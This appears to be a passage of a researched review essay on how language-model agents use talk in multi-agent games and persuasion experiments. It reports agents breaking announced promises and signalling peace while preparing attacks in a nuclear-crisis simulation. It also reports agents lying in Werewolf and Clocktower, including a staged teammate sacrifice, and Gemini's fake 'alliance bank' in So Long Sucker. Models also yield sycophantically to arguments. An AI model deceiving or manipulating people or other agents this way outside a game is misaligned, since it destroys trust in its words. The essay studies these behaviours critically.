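The researchers generated these announcements instead of having the models write them. For every possible combination, they told a model which announcement was its own and what the others had announced, then asked it to act. This ensures that every model faces the same choices, but it includes announcements that no sensible player would make. For example, if everyone in the Volunteer's Dilemma has announced that they will not volunteer, a model that then volunteers breaks its word but saves the whole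 group. The 56.6% is therefore an average over possible situations, not an estimate of how often agents break promises in practice.

The study also argues that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own. That may be true in the Diner's Dilemma, but Claude agents kept every promise in Weakest Link, which suggests that it depends on the game.

GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 of these cases and rated how far each model acknowledged that it was breaking its word. In most cases, the reasoning showed no sign that the model had noticed. In the repeated games, by contrast, the prompt asked each agent to plan its announcement, and the lies were premeditated. A model that is given an announcement may ignore it and choose the action with the highest payoff.

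### Steadier play and more cooperative play

Every agent in *When Agents Lie* could talk, so the study can't show whether talking helped. Two studies from Northeastern University compare games with and without messages, but they mainly examine how steadily agents play. This is different from how well they cooperate, since an agent that always defects is perfectly steady.

Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Both agents in a pair ran on the same small model, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in half the games each sent a one-sentence message before every move. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the average cooperation rate over the ten rounds and measured how far the actual rates strayed from it, so cooperation that collapsed smoothly would also count as steady. They compared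 games with and without messages for each of four models and six ways of describing the game (as a business deal, for example). Messages made play significantly steadier in 17 of the 24 comparisons.

Lorè and colleagues then ran four kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and counted how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Much of the reduction came from two models. Without messages, 91.5% of agents running on Qwen 2.5 and 83.2% of those running on Granite 3.3 switched actions after every round. They did this even in a game where one action always gave a higher payoff. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 and 74 for Granite 3.3, but by only 8 for Falcon 3 and 15 for Gemma 2.

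In this study the agents also cooperated more. In each of the four games, both players earn more if they both choose action A than if they both choose B. Messages raised the share of A choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round. The highest possible payoff was 5.

To control for the effect of extra text, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the recorded games and altered only the latest message. They then calculated how much each version reduced the expected rate of switching, in percentage points, compared with no message:

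| Text shown to the agent | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The real message had a clear effect of its own only on Qwen. Unrelated text steadied Falcon as much as the real message did, and the latest message did not steady Gemma or Granite. Granite's large overall improvement must have come from something else, such as earlier messages or the effect of writing its own. Even Qwen may not have been learning about its partner's plans, since its own words had the same effect (13.1 points) when the researchers presented them as its partner's.

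Another test showed that the models' responses to messages depended on their partners' recent actions. The researchers gave each agent a standard message that stressed either mutual benefit or self-interest. If the partner had just chosen A, Gemma was 11.9 points more likely to switch after the selfish message than after the friendly one. If the partner had just chosen B, it was 24.3 points less likely to switch after the selfish message. The other three models showed the same kind of interaction, though it was weak in Qwen. Averaging over both situations would partly cancel out Gemma's responses, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the message had no effect.

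### Peace before anyone had read a message

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) found that public messages made war less common in a two-agent game. Each agent chooses whether to attack or do nothing. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing and worst if the roles are reversed, and both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Any attack ends the game. Without public messages, 65% of games ended in war, compared with 42.5% when agents could post messages that both could read.

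Some agents used the messages to propose rules. One GPT-5 agent suggested that if either side wanted to stop cooperating, it should "announce it one turn in advance so we both attack together." This rule would remove the advantage of a surprise attack. GPT-5 Mini relied on simple pledges and asked for the same in return, while Claude Sonnet wrote about partnership and counted the periods of peace so far. About 29% of GPT-5's messages proposed rules, but 49% openly argued for attacking.

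Reading these rules did not keep the peace, because the whole difference between games with and without messages arose before any agent had read one. Agents could read a message only in the period after its author had sent it, and 33 of the 34 wars in the games with messages began in the first period. Among games that got past the first period, 46 of 47 stayed peaceful with messages and 28 of 29 without them.

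The messages therefore did not persuade anyone in the usual sense. Perhaps agents were more willing to try peace because they knew they could talk later, or because they posted a public pledge with their first action. Messages cut the war rate by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini, but only 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet never went to war in either version.

Sonnet stopped showing restraint when Chupilkin told the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods. Every such game ended in war, whichever model was playing, usually in the first period. The agents reasoned that peace could not hold in the last period and so was not worth keeping earlier. This version had no public messages, so it is unknown whether promises could hold when agents know when the game will end.

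### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. In 18 of them, the two models came from different developers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

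Their rivals noticed the mismatches. One wrote that a rival's inconsistent signals suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and assumed deception. The harness encouraged this suspicion by prompting every model to judge its opponent's credibility. It also kept reminding models of turns in which an opponent had gone far beyond its stated intentions, even though its record of most past actions faded with time.

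Weighing actions more heavily than words could also mislead a model. With a small probability, the harness replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. The opponent saw an action harsher than the one the player had signaled, as it would if the player had lied. An honest player could explain that the action was an accident, but a player who had lied could give the same explanation.

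Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. A threatened model would reduce its level of violence but never made concessions or withdrew. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios. When nearly every opponent makes a threat at some point, a threat reveals little about the opponent that made it.

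Payne also found that conflicts escalated faster when both sides had high credibility. Believable promises of restraint help players cooperate, but in these crises the believable statements were often threats.

### Cooperation between models from different developers

The evidence that talk helps comes almost entirely from models playing copies of themselves. Both Northeastern studies and Chupilkin paired each model with itself. Copies share the same habits, so each is likely to predict roughly what the other will do. This makes cooperation look easier than it would be among agents from different companies.

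Of the games Shi and colleagues used, Weakest Link best shows how mixed groups behave when their interests overlap. Agents in the same group earned almost the same amount, but a single agent from a different model could lower everyone's earnings. Five Claude agents earned 5 each, while four Claude agents and a GPT agent that announced first earned about 3.8 each. A Claude agent could also raise the earnings of others. Five GPT agents averaged 0.62, but four GPT agents and one Claude agent averaged about 1.5 when Claude announced first and about 0.8 when it announced last. In three of the four combinations of a lone agent and a majority that involved Claude, the group did better when a Claude agent announced first. This could be chance, since each set-up was repeated only 20 times, but it is what one would expect if an early promise of high effort led the others to try harder.

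When agents' interests conflict, as in the Diner's Dilemma, a model's behaviour with copies of itself poorly predicts how it will fare with other models. Llama agents did best of all the models when they played together, but worst when a single Llama agent played with other models. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers should test the actual combination of models before deploying it.

The best remedy depends on why Llama loses. If it takes announcements too seriously, it may be enough to tell every agent that announcements are not binding. If it tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce, that instruction won't help, and its developer would have to change how it plays. To find out, a researcher could have the other four diners order the expensive dish every time and vary only what they announce. If Llama ordered the cheap dish equally often whatever they said, misplaced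 trust could not be why it loses. The experiment would be cheap, since Shi and colleagues spent about $1,685 on all 126 of their set-ups.

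## Hidden-role and betrayal games: where words do move votes

A villager in Werewolf can't work out the right vote from visible moves alone, whereas an agent in the Diner's Dilemma can work out which dish is best for it without listening to anyone. Past votes and night-time killings offer some clues, but they usually fit many different sets of roles. One villager, the Seer, secretly learns one player's role each night. If the Seer finds a werewolf, the other villagers can use the discovery only if the Seer announces it and they believe the announcement, and a werewolf can falsely announce the same thing.

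Hidden-role and betrayal games provide the best evidence that language-model agents can persuade one another. But many studies of these games report only which team won, and a team can win without changing anyone's vote.

### A game with little but words

In the board game The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word from a list of 16 that everyone can see. The fourth, the chameleon, knows only the list. Each player says one word, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. If they choose correctly, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word, so the other three need to show that they know it without giving it away.

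Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, ran 100 games for each of six models, with GPT-5 always playing the chameleon:

| Model playing the informed players | Chameleon caught | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
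| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

The chameleon is chosen at random, and the players do nothing but speak before the vote. If they ignored each other's words, they would catch the chameleon about 25% of the time. GPT-5 players caught it 64% of the time, so what they said must have affected the votes. With 100 games, the margin of error around 25% is about 8.5 points, so Llama and Qwen may have been guessing.

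This didn't require anyone to argue well. The informed players mostly revealed too much, as models did in Coup, and the chameleon learned the secret from them. They would have won more often if they had all said the same meaningless word every time. They would then have caught the chameleon in a quarter of games, and its guess at the secret would have failed 15 times in 16, for a win rate of 23%.

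### What an accusation does to a listener

Much of what players say in Werewolf is accusation. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how far a single accusation shifts a listener's beliefs. They took 1,224 messages from 200 seven-player games between models. Some messages voiced a suspicion, and others stated outright that a player was a wolf. They put 40 open-weight model configurations in the position of a surviving villager. Before seeing a message, each rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). Afterwards, it reported how far the message had shifted each rating.

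A direct accusation shifted the accused player an average of 0.98 points towards "wolf" when the accuser was a villager, and 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. A mere suspicion had at most about half the effect. Accusing somebody also made the accuser look more innocent, even when the accuser was a wolf.

When listeners already trusted the accuser, their suspicion of the accused player rose by almost the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96). Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of credulity, but a listener who mistakenly trusts a wolf can't be expected to treat its accusations differently unless something in the wording gives the wolf away. More worryingly, the smaller models also became more suspicious of players accused by someone they distrusted. Models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted these accusations better. When a distrusted wolf accused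 someone, these larger models became slightly less suspicious of the accused player (−0.12) and more suspicious of the wolf (+0.47).

Asking a model how far a message has shifted its view may itself encourage it to report a shift. These shifts are also only in stance, and a player's vote can differ from its stated belief. In a game logged by *MafiaScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting games of Mafia (another name for Werewolf), a player called Gray reported that Logan was Mafia and Bailey was a Villager, then voted against Bailey.

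### From a changed belief to a changed vote

*MafiaScope* can also return to a saved point in a game, replace what one player said, and play on. The experimenters tried 20 versions of a statement by a player called Dana, including the original. The original led to a Mafia win, but three of the alternatives led to Villager wins.

That is the right kind of comparison, but it needs more repetition. Across eight such decisions, the Villagers won 9 of 160 continuations, or about 6%. If every continuation had that same chance regardless of the statement, at least one of the eight decisions would still, more likely than not, show three or more Villager wins. The alternatives could also change whom the speaker voted for, so they didn't isolate the effect of words.

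*Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a six-player Werewolf tournament whose harness can record how each player intends to vote before and after every daytime message, much like the comparison of orders in Diplomacy. In one game, three villagers, including the Seer, correctly accused a wolf called Liam, who seemed certain to be eliminated. His partner Grace argued that three near-identical accusations were the real sign of a conspiracy. Both were played by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mayor, a villager with the power to break ties, accepted Grace's argument and led the vote to eliminate the Seer.

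In another game from the tournament, Eve, the Seer, announced that Bob was a wolf. Bob, played by Grok 4, replied that he was the real Seer and that Eve was the wolf. His partner Hugo supported him, and the only other villager left voted with them against Eve.

That villager could have worked out the truth from who was accusing whom. Two of the other three players had to be wolves, assuming both wolves were still playing. If Eve was one of them, then a wolf was trying to eliminate its own partner, which made no sense when removing one more villager would win them the game. Bob and Hugo were the only pair behaving like partners.

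Other villagers did reason this way. GPT-5 caught a Gemini wolf that mentioned whom the wolves had attacked, which an ordinary villager could not have known. Two GPT-OSS wolves defended themselves in nearly the same words, and the village voted them both out.

These are selected games, so they show that speeches can turn a vote but not how often. Training experiments are more systematic. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained small models by rewarding them for particular results in games against fixed models. When they rewarded an agent only for winning, its progress was erratic. In Werewolf, its win rate peaked at about 88% during training but ended at about 38%.

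Researchers had more success when they rewarded agents directly for steering other players' votes. In One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf, and in Avalon, where players vote on who should go on missions, agents learned to move others' decisions towards their chosen targets. The other models stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the trained agent's behaviour. These gains depended heavily on how the researchers defined the reward. Agents improved more reliably at reading other players. In Avalon, one small model's accuracy at telling good players from evil ones rose from about 55% to 78%.

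### A lie confirmed by a real event

For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 having models play Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. The evil players know one another and protect their leader, the Demon, who kills somebody each night. The good players don't know who is on their side. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and the good players win by executing the Demon. Most players also have a special power, and some powers reveal information about other players.

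In one game, copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the evil team and copies of Claude Opus 5.5 played the good team. The deception went as follows:

1. The Demon, called Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who receives information about who might be evil.
2. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, an evil character whose power helps the team even after the Baron dies. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."
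3. Harper accused Alex, and the village executed him.
4. The Undertaker, a good player who can learn the role of someone the village has executed, announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's information was real.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and kept killing good players at night until the evil team won.

Harper's claim to be the Investigator was weak evidence, since any evil player could have made it. It became persuasive when an honest player checked the accusation with a power that Harper could not fake. The accusation was true, and Harper had lied only about how it knew.

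Suppose the village at first thought Harper equally likely to be a real Investigator or an impostor, and that a real Investigator's accusation is right 60% of the time and an impostor's 10%, because impostors seldom give up a teammate. The Undertaker's report is then six times as likely if Harper is honest, so the village should be about 86% sure that Harper is. If impostors gave up a teammate half the time, the report would be only 1.2 times as likely, and the village should be about 55% sure. Giving up a teammate therefore earns an impostor the most trust from opponents who don't expect it.

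How much a sacrifice should reassure the village also depends on how much it hurts the evil team. Getting a teammate executed normally hurts the team, so it is reasonable to see it as a sign of honesty, much as an employer in Spence's model treats education as a sign of productivity. But losing a Baron does the team unusually little harm. The Undertaker's discovery of a Baron should therefore have reassured the village less than finding an evil character who had to stay alive to use its power.

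Without the accusation, Alex's execution would have revealed nothing about Harper, and without the execution, Harper would have been one more player claiming a useful role. An agent that gives more weight to actions than to words, as zie1ony thought poker agents did, can still be deceived this way if its opponent arranges an action that supports the lie.

In the six-player tournament, a later release of Kimi K2, when playing as a wolf, often joined or led the vote against its own partner once the village had turned on that partner. It then used the trust this earned to direct the next eliminations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar, reasoning that its one vote could not save its partner anyway.

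Players whom the game has proved good can also mislead others by mistake. In earlier Clocktower games between Claude models, a player called Emily, whose power had proved she was good, invented a rule under which another player's claim had to be false. Three good players cited the rule in their reasoning and voted for the execution she wanted. The target happened to be the Demon, so the mistake helped the good team. Evil players in those games rarely planned together unless prompted to, so Alex's offer to die looks like an advance.

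### How far the Clocktower results go

In a second game that Patel describes, a model planned to exploit an event that had not happened yet. Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The village had correctly identified Jules as the Demon, largely at the urging of the Saint, a good player whose execution immediately loses the game for the good team. One evil player knew that she would secretly become the new Demon if Jules died.

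So she called for Jules's execution too, but added that if the game continued afterwards, the village should execute the supposed Saint next, because a continuing game would suggest that Jules had been innocent and the Saint had misled everyone. The Saint, sure that Jules was the Demon, called this a fair deal. Jules used his last words to hold the village to it. The game would continue, but only because the Demon had a successor, so the evil team was again using a real event to make a false story believable.

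To rank the models, Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the Elo scale. Under the Elo formula, a model with a lead of *D* points should win a share of games equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

which is about 92% for a lead of 430.

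The ranking rewards models for resisting deception as well as for deceiving. According to *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), OpenAI's advantage came mainly from playing on the good side. Its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence, while Anthropic's were nearly as good as OpenAI's at lying. Models therefore seem to differ in how easily others persuade them, and a result from one may not hold for another. They also change quickly, as Blanco reports that GPT-5.4, from March 2026, ranked 580 points below Astra, which implies it would lose 97% of their games.

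Patel found that the models were still limited in long-term strategy and reasoning. His ranking counts wins, not changed votes, and he chose the two games above because they were impressive. Still, the Undertaker in Harper's game said openly why it now believed Harper, which a win rate does not show. The benchmark's site has published 538 games with every player's reasoning, so a researcher could find claims that preceded a change of vote and replay those games without the claims.

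### Studies that mostly count wins

In *Among Them* (2025), Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues had eight models play 640 games based on the video game Among Us. Four crewmates try to complete tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone discusses it and votes on whom to eject. Impostors won 39.4% of games. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best as impostor, winning 51.3%, and larger models had no overall advantage.

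Another model checked the players' sentences for 25 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic, distraction and gaslighting, and found 22 of them, though its labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators. Players who used more persuasive phrases won less often (a correlation of −0.24). This doesn't show that persuasion backfired, because a player under suspicion has more to say in its own defence. The correlation also seems to combine impostors with crewmates, and impostors won less often than crewmates.

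Crewmates can win this game without anyone changing a vote, by finishing their tasks or lasting 40 rounds. Idziejczak and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was the easiest model to deceive, based on its few wins as a crewmate, but a crewmate team can also lose because it is slow at its tasks.

In the clearest case of words moving votes, an impostor called Dave accidentally confessed by beginning a message with "As Dave the impostor" before giving an alibi. The other players quoted his confession and voted him out, even though two of them had seen him where he claimed to be. Impostors made slips like this in 31 games, but crewmates directly noticed in only eight.

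In the board game Secret Hitler, a liberal majority tries to identify a hidden fascist team. Players elect governments, whose members choose policies from cards the others can't see, so a fascist can blame a bad policy on the cards. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) compared models with human players and simple rule-based programs. The programs' votes agreed with those of expert humans 86.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for Llama 3.1 70B.

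Models playing fascists tended to damage their own side's position and often revealed hidden information. Their games were about 40% shorter than human games. Telling the models to reason step by step or giving them a memory did not improve their play, and in fascist roles it lowered win rates by up to 23.2%. Bauer concludes that such models are ineffective at sustained manipulation. However, Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Astra kept up a false identity for an entire Clocktower game. The voting figures also don't establish whether messages changed votes, since a model can disagree with experts because someone misled it or because it misread the game on its own.

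Kaggle Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard gives even less information about individual votes. Each model plays both villager and werewolf, and in January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. Kelly writes that they used inconsistencies they spotted in other players' behaviour to build agreement among their teammates. If so, they were changing votes, but the announcement gives only ranks, not how many players changed their minds.

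### The alliance bank

So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, makes persuasion hard to avoid. Four players place coloured chips on piles and capture one another's chips. They can also give chips away, and a player who runs out is eliminated unless another player donates one. Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end.

In January 2026, a developer ran 162 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, recording 15,736 decisions and 4,768 messages. GPT-OSS won 67% of the short games and Gemini won 9%. In the longest games, which lasted about 54 turns, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS won 10%.

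Gemini repeatedly offered to hold its rivals' chips in an "alliance bank" and promised to return them once the board was clear. Later it announced that the bank was closed and kept the chips. The fake bank made taking other players' chips look routine. In 107 cases, Gemini's private reasoning contradicted its public messages, for example when it planned to betray a player while offering them an alliance. In 16 games against copies of itself, though, it never mentioned the bank. The copies talked about taking turns fairly instead, and each won about a quarter of the games.

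Giving up a chip is an action, so if a player handed one over because of the bank, that would be a clear case of action-level persuasion. The published results don't include how many chips changed hands after Gemini proposed the bank, or how many would have changed hands without it. A high win rate isn't enough to show that the proposal persuaded anyone, because Gemini's opponents may have been playing badly.

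People who tried the online version had good reason to suspect this. They complained that the agents' talk didn't match the game. Agents congratulated one another on captures that had not happened, or announced a capture and then started a new pile. One agent insisted that a human player had eliminated others when all four players were still in the game. Another visitor won easily without forming any alliance. Some illegal moves also seemed to make chips disappear, which confused the other agents.

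The developer replied that the online version used lighter models and that the results came from longer games between AI players. That may explain some of the poor play, but it doesn't rule out similar confusion in the recorded games. An agent that has lost track of who holds which chips may give them away without being persuaded.

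## Persuasion experiments: changed opinions and changed behaviour

Outside games, researchers usually test persuasion by asking a model for its view, showing it arguments against that view, and asking again. They count the model as persuaded if its answer changes. Success rates are often far higher than the 7% to 21% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for changed orders in Diplomacy. But in most of these tests, the model loses nothing by changing its answer, and researchers don't check whether it then acts differently.

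### Ask, persuade, ask again

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and about safety. If a model's first answer was right, it received three messages in a row promoting a plausible wrong answer. If its first answer was wrong, the messages promoted the right one. Each message asserted that the promoted answer was correct, and most also argued for it. The researchers repeated the original question after every message.

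GPT-4o answered 56% of the knowledge questions correctly before any persuasion and 27% after three misleading messages. It kept about 49% of the answers it had first got right. Tan and colleagues describe the 27% as the share of correct answers kept, but their results table shows that it is a share of all the questions.

| | Gave up a correct answer | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 51% | 85% |
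| GPT-4o, safety | 12% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 97% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 94% | 72% |

On the knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B nearly always switched, whether the new answer was right or wrong, so its final answer reflected little more than the last message it received. GPT-4o was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted half of the false corrections. On safety, it resisted most of the misleading messages but also most of the valid ones.

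The arguments added surprisingly little to plain repetition. For the seven open-weight models, repeating the wrong answer overturned 76% of correct answers, and none of the six kinds of argument did better. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, repetition overturned 32% and evidence-based arguments 41%. Much of the effect therefore came from models deferring to an assertion rather than responding to reasons. Deferring can be reasonable, since someone who corrects an exam answer often knows the right one. Tan and colleagues did not include a neutral conversation for comparison, so some of the changes may have come from models that were guessing and would have answered differently anyway.

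### Deciding a case after hearing one side or both

All nine of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested newer ones on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which real judges had disagreed. Four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, wrote arguments for both sides. Each of 20 judge set-ups then read the facts and one argument for each party, each written by a different model, and chose a winner.

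These cases have no agreed right answer, so Suttle and Lillis measured how much the result depended on who had argued the case. If two advocates met in *n* trials and won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, the judge's persuadability was

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate won 75 of 100 trials, the score is 50/200, or 0.25, which is that advocate's win rate minus one half. Each advocate argued for a randomly assigned party, so a judge that ignored the arguments would score about zero. Every judge scored above that. Between the most unevenly matched advocates, the stronger one won 63% to 91% of trials, depending on the judge.

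A low score can also mean that a judge can't tell good arguments from bad. GPT-5 nano, with its reasoning set to a minimum, had the lowest average score. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties, it changed its decision in 58% of trials, about as often as a judge that tossed a coin would. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in only 11%.

They then ran the standard one-sided test with the same cases. Each model first decided a case from the facts alone. It then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to its own earlier decision. The table shows how often the decision changed, with the higher reasoning setting first in each pair:

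| Judge | Argument in a fresh prompt | Argument as a reply to its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7%, 11% | 10%, 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17%, 19% | 11%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11%, 18% | 55%, 66% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74%, 76% | 46%, 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44%, 29% | 75%, 88% |
| GPT-5 nano | 70%, 82% | 53%, 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72%, 81% | 78%, 84% |

With a fresh prompt, the large closed models changed their decisions in 14% of trials on average, and the small ones in 64%. But the two large open-weight models, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3 32B, changed theirs in 81%, so size can't be the whole explanation. The amount of reasoning mattered less than size. The set-up with more reasoning changed its decision less often in 13 of the 20 comparisons that the full results allow, and Suttle and Lillis call the differences small and inconsistent.

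The argument may not have caused some of these changes. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its higher reasoning setting, repeatedly decided the cases from the facts alone, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two such decisions on the same case would differ roughly 8% to 15% of the time. Its 7% change rate is therefore no evidence that the argument influenced it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hard to persuade when an argument came in a fresh prompt, but it changed its mind more than half the time when the same argument came as a reply to its own decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models can acquire when developers train them to be helpful. When two advocates argue opposite sides, the model has no single user opinion to agree with.

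### Does a changed opinion affect the next task?

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent that has just read a persuasive message does an unrelated task differently, an effect they call persuasion propagation.

The first experiment measured how easily three small models changed their opinions on controversial topics. Each model chose between two opposing claims, read a one-sentence argument for the claim it had rejected, and chose again. It then answered eight unrelated questions and chose a third time, which showed whether any change had lasted.

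GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B would both look highly persuadable without a baseline that used no persuasion technique. GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance and kept the new one in 63% to 69% of all trials, depending on the technique, compared with 52% in the baseline. The techniques therefore added only 12 to 18 percentage points. The model was unstable even without them, giving a different answer the second time in 80% of baseline trials. Llama 3.1 8B made a lasting change in 87% of baseline trials, but in only 66% to 81% of trials when the researchers tried to persuade it.

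The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano and went as follows:

1. The agent says which of two opposing claims it agrees with more.
2. It reads either a persuasive sentence for the other claim or a neutral message.
3. It says whether it agrees, restates the position in its own words, and names one consideration it would apply if the topic came up again.
4. The researchers ask for its stance again, to see whether it has changed and whether the change lasts.
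5. The agent starts an unrelated task, either writing code that must pass a set of tests or researching a topic on the web.

For example, an agent might read that geoengineering is too risky and then research ways to help a friend quit smoking. In a third version, the agent went straight to the task with no earlier conversation. The averages per run were:

| | No earlier conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
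|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Web research: searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Web research: domains (separate websites) | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding: time (seconds) | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |

Jeong and colleagues report that persuasion lengthened web research by 56% and increased the number of domains by 16% compared with a neutral conversation. Compared with no conversation, persuasion lengthened the research by 15% and left the number of domains almost unchanged. Research lasted 34 seconds longer after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one, but about 22 of those seconds arose because agents spent less time on research after a neutral conversation than after none.

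The coding results follow the same pattern. Agents worked about twice as fast after persuasion as after neutral talk, but slightly more slowly than when they had no conversation.

In the web experiment, the neutral conversation changed the agents' behaviour more than the persuasive one did, so it was a poor stand-in for normal behaviour, even though it controlled for the length and structure of the conversation. Unrelated text also affected play in the repeated games that Lorè and colleagues studied. A stronger version of the web experiment would use many different neutral conversations to show how much behaviour varies when nobody is trying to persuade the agent.

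Changed opinions don't seem to explain the extra research. After a persuasive conversation, agents that kept their new stance spent 95 seconds on web research and visited 2.41 domains, while the others spent 98 seconds and visited 2.44. The agents weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, so this isn't a strict experiment. Still, if changed opinions had caused the extra research, the unpersuaded agents should have behaved more like those that had the neutral conversation. It seems more likely that the text itself affected the agents, whether or not they accepted the claim.

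Jeong and colleagues also tested whether more persuadable agents changed their behaviour more. They compared combinations of persuasion technique and persona (a short description of the agent's style) and found no reliable relationship between persuadability and behaviour change on any measure. This makes sense, because a view about geoengineering gives an agent no reason to run more searches about smoking.

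The test was also weak because GPT-4.1 nano's rates of lasting stance change ranged only from 61% to 75% across these combinations. Each rate appears to come from 28 trials, which gives a margin of error of about 17 points, so chance could account for the whole range. With so little real variation in persuadability, even a strong relationship would be hard to detect.

Writing an opinion into the agent's instructions had a clearer effect. Agents told in their prompt that they believed a claim and should act accordingly ran 3.2 searches on average, while those told that they disbelieved it ran 4.4. An opinion can therefore affect an unrelated task when the instructions tell the agent to act on it.

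The main experiment covered only one small model and five tasks of each kind. The model also did poorly on the web task. It was told to extract information from at least five websites but averaged about two and a half domains at best. A more capable agent might follow its instructions more closely and be less affected by earlier conversation.

### Influence that spreads through a network

An agent that changes its stance may pass the new one on to others. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations of this, each with 18 to 42 agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and real Twitter networks determined who followed whom. One persuader promoted a policy statement, and in half the runs a second persuader opposed it. The remaining agents read their feeds for ten rounds and could post, comment, repost, like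 or follow.

In this study, an agent's belief is its answer to a question about the statement, which it receives after every round. The question has seven options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The software reads the probability *p*ₖ that the model gives to each option *k* and calculates

*b* = Σ *p*ₖ(*k* − 1)/6,

which runs from 0 to 1. An agent that splits its probability equally between the fourth and fifth options scores 0.58. This measure picks up shifts too small to change the chosen option, but it still measures only stance. The agents had no tools and no outside tasks in which a changed belief could make a difference.

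With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks shifted their beliefs by at least 0.10 toward the persuader's position, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did, perhaps because each agent saw more posts from others. With two opposing persuaders, average beliefs ended close to the answer the model gives when asked about the statement with no context.

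To trace how influence spread, the study also relates each change in belief to the posts an agent had just seen. When two persuaders competed, each post seen directly from one of them was associated with a shift of between 0.0025 and 0.007 towards that persuader's position. An agent saw about 50 such posts from each side, so the shifts add up to between 0.16 and 0.32 over a run. Posts from the opposing persuader that other agents passed on had a smaller association, adding up to between 0.015 and 0.053. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, each relayed post from the opposing side was associated with about as large a shift as a direct one.

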